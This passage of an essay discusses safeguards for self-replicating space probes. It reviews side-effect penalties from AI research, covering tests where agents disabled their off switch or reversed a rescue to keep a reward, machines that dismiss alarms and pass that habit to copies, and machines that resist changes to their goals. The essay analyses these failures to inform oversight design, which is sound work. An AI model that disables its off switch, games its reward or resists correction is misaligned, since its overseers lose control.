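Kowald argues that errors would eventually break the machines because slightly worn tools make slightly worse tools. This is a hardware problem, so it would occur even if the machines' data were copied perfectly. In Kowald's toy model, each generation works 95% as well as the one before, and copying stops when performance falls to 10%, which happens after 45 generations ($0.95^{45} \approx 0.1$). With stars five light-years apart, the expansion never gets beyond 225 light-years. It slows well before then, taking 29,000 years to cover the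 first 100 light-years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

For the machines in this model to last 10,000 generations, each generation would have to lose less than 0.023% of its performance instead of 5%. But the losses don't have to add up. Kowald notes that in living cells, the ribosomes that build proteins also build new ribosomes, accurately enough that the error rate settles at a steady level. A factory could do better by checking its tools against the stored plans and against natural standards that never wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom.

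Kowald accepts that a lasting probe is possible but thinks nobody would have a reason to build one, since builders who live a few thousand years at most would prefer a probe that copies itself quickly. This argument doesn't apply to makers who are writing rules for the society in Case B, because they clearly care about what happens in two million years.

The practical doubts are harder to answer. In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist suspects that ageing materials and gaps in the manufacturing chain will limit the probes. The metallurgist asks whether any material could survive more than 10,000 years of flight, and whether anyone has worked out every step from asteroid iron to finished machine parts.

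A machine with a perfect copy of the rule could still mine a living moon if its sensors failed before its drills did, because it would not detect the life there. A complete breakdown would be safer, since the machine could no longer mine. The planted traces of life described earlier would expose failed sensors, so every generation should have to pass that test before it mines or copies itself.

### When the words no longer fit

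A rule written in 1650 to protect every plant and animal wouldn't have covered microbes, because nobody had seen one yet. Perfect copying would have preserved that gap for 10,000 generations. The word "irreversible" is also a problem, because even landing on a moon leaves a dent and burns fuel that the machine can't recover.

AI researchers have tried to express "avoid irreversible change" as a formula that needs no list of things to protect. Side effects are changes to the world that the machine's task didn't call for, and the formula subtracts a penalty for them from the machine's reward. Calculating the penalty requires a baseline to compare the world with and a way to measure the difference.

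Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many possible situations the machine has put out of reach. Let $R(x, s)$ be how easily the machine can get from situation $x$ to situation $s$, from 0 for never to 1 for immediately. If $x$ is the present situation, $b$ is the baseline and $N$ is the number of possible situations, the penalty is

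$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(b, s) - R(x, s),\ 0\big).$$

They tested this on small grid worlds. In one, a box blocked the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushed it into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, didn't prevent this. No available push could be undone, so they all got the same maximum penalty. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still move it.

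The choice of baseline matters just as much. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the world as the agent first found it, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. On the ocean moon in Case A, the same baseline would give the machine a reason to stop the microbes from evolving.

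The obvious alternative, comparing the world with how it would have been if the machine had never acted, caused trouble in a third test. The agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A machine with this baseline might deflect the asteroid in Case B and then steer it back towards the planet.

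Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the effects of each action, including delayed ones, with the effects of doing nothing at that moment. They illustrate a remaining weakness with a car on a winding road. If the car's computer did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill anyway, so the computer gets no penalty for spilling it on the seats. Similarly, if an orbiter without constant steering would crash into the moon and contaminate the ice, the penalty for contaminating the ice some other way could be close to zero.

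Even with a good baseline, relative reachability may protect the wrong things. Suppose the machine describes the moon by only two facts, whether the microbes are alive and whether a certain boulder is in one piece. Killing the microbes makes two of the four possible situations unreachable, and so does cracking the boulder, so the penalty is 0.5 in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some situations more weight, perhaps based on human feedback. That would help, but people would then have to say what matters, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. And if the machine hasn't detected the microbes, killing them adds no penalty.

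The penalty also depends on what the machine could restore, so it restrains the machine less as the machine becomes more powerful. If the machine kept some frozen cells and could restock the ocean later, killing everything in the ocean would put nothing permanently out of reach, and a version of the penalty that ignores delay would be zero.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a related gap. An assistant can take away a bystander's influence without making any outcome unreachable, as long as someone else can still bring that outcome about. In Case B, the machine could take control of the inhabitants' rivers and harvests without a penalty. The paper favours measuring how much the bystander's own actions affect the future, which would work better for farmers than for microbes.

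Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure something different. They give the machine a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them. If $Q_i(a)$ is how well it could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\big|.$$

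The machine then scales this penalty to a standard size, multiplies it by $\lambda$, and maximises its ordinary reward minus the result. A larger $\lambda$ makes the machine more cautious.

Turner and colleagues ran five grid-world tests in which the agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Their method passed all five. Relative reachability failed two, because its agent disabled the switch and put the vase back. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and to penalising only losses, and expect it would pass if it used their choices for both.

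The successful agent had a perfect model of its tiny world, and a version without one failed the off-switch test. No machine will have a perfect model of an alien ocean. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings, but such an agent can still protect only what it thinks might be there.

In Case A, attainable utility preservation would discourage the machine from dismantling the moon, since that would greatly change what it could do later. Microbes under the ice hardly affect what the machine can do, so it might kill them with a contaminated drill for almost no penalty. The method also penalises gains in ability, which is why the agent left its off switch alone. But the machine would gain enormous ability by building a copy of itself, so a large $\lambda$ would stop the expansion altogether. If the makers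 exempt copying, the penalty no longer covers the machine's biggest effect on the galaxy.

Later researchers have taken these ideas beyond toy worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With only one random extra goal, the agent finished its task while avoiding many side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some kinds of side effect, but traced several unsolved problems to basic design choices. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents and note that the original method gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

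*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours, some of which would harm an absent team. The penalty cut the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%). The microbes in Case A are much like the absent team, and a rule that still allowed more than half the harm wouldn't protect them well enough.

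According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on side effects in language-model agents has tested finished agents rather than trained them to do better. One such test, *HarvestBench* (2026), resembles Case A because it measures whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals not mentioned in its task.

The makers could use these penalties as an extra precaution near a discovery, but they shouldn't rely on them. A crude physical rule, such as treating the release of anything that can reproduce as permanent, protects the moon even if the machine doesn't know what lives there.

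### A machine that finds a way round

The threat of "deliberate action" in *AGI and Lock-in* includes action by the machine itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models, while working on assigned tasks, tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. An expanding AI trying to settle a star system could discount signs of life in the same way.

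A checksum would not detect this failure, because every bit of the rule would be correct. The machine would still have the rule never to mine a living moon, but it would misclassify each living moon as dead.

Copying could spread the habit of explaining away alarms. Suppose one machine in a million learns to do this and passes the habit on to its copies. Because they stop less often, its line produces 1% more descendants per generation than the others. If nothing else limited their numbers, this line would be as numerous as all the others combined after about 1,400 generations, and crossing the galaxy would take about 10,000.

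The makers can prevent most of this by having each factory install the original mind from the checked file. Each machine would pass on what it had learned about stars, ores and alien chemistry only as records, so a bad habit would end with the machine that picked it up. A machine could still write a persuasive account of why alarms are usually wrong, so the records should contain measurements rather than advice. Reinstalling the original mind also doesn't help if that mind already had the habit.

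### Permanent mistakes or captured rules

The better the machines preserve the rule, the longer its mistakes last. The rule from 1650, for example, would never protect the moon in Case A, however faithfully the machines followed it. But if the makers allow changes, someone who wants the moon's metals could gain control of the process for changing the rule and remove the protection.

A machine also has to accept changes, but it may resist them because a new goal would interfere with its present one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a mathematical method for converting a goal into one that accepts updates, and proves that under certain conditions the machine can otherwise behave as before. One condition, roughly, is that having the converted goal makes no other difference to what happens. A rival could break that condition by forging updates, which it has a reason to do only if the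 machine accepts them.

There are three main ways to make the rule changeable, or to limit the damage if it is wrong:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Limits how many systems a mistaken rule can affect | Ends a good expansion as well as a bad one |
| Signed updates | Let people correct the rule | Whoever controls the keys can remove protections |
| Mutual inspection among copies | Catches a machine that has drifted from the rest | Preserves any mistake they all share |

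Any expiry date should apply to the permission to expand, because if the protections expired instead, every reserve would open for mining on the same day. The makers could turn Kowald's breakdown into a deliberate limit by giving each line of machines a counter that stops copying after 45 generations. With ten-light-year hops, 45 generations would take 90,000 years and keep the machines within 450 light-years of Earth, a region of nearly 900,000 systems. If one system in a million has life, the machines would probably find one living world or none. People could then see how the machines had behaved before allowing another 45 generations.

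Crossing the galaxy would take more than 200 such renewals. Any copy whose counter failed would keep reproducing after the others had stopped, much as a cancer cell escapes the limit on how often it can divide. Storing the counter five times protects it from accidents, but not from a machine that deliberately changes it to allow more generations.

Signed updates are more flexible, and the earlier precautions against forgery apply to them too. The makers could also set a 1,000-year delay on any change that removes a protection, including the permission to deflect asteroids. Changes that add a protection would take effect on arrival. If someone stole the keys and sent an order to open the reserves, people on Earth would have 1,000 years to send a cancellation. It would arrive in time anywhere in the galaxy, because both messages travel at the speed of light. The delay fails if the thieves keep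 control for more than 1,000 years.

Factories could inspect each other without contacting Earth. Before a factory launches a new machine, two neighbouring factories could compare the machine's checksum with their own and review the factory's records of how it handled each alarm. If the neighbours are ten light-years away, a message and its reply would take 20 years, which is only 2% of the time Barlow allows for building. The neighbours would have to rely on the records they received, so each factory should also have a sealed recorder that it can't edit.

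Inspectors that share a blind spot might even suppress a correction. Suppose one machine correctly concludes that some slow-growing crystals are alive and stops mining them. Its neighbours, which have the same text but reached a different conclusion, would see it as defective. Inspectors should therefore be able to block a launch or stop a mine, but never to make another machine stop protecting something.

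If the makers want to make one part of this system unchangeable, the generation limit is the best candidate. People who later decide it was too strict can launch new machines, but if someone gains control of the rule and uses it to open the reserves, nobody can bring back the life the machines destroy.
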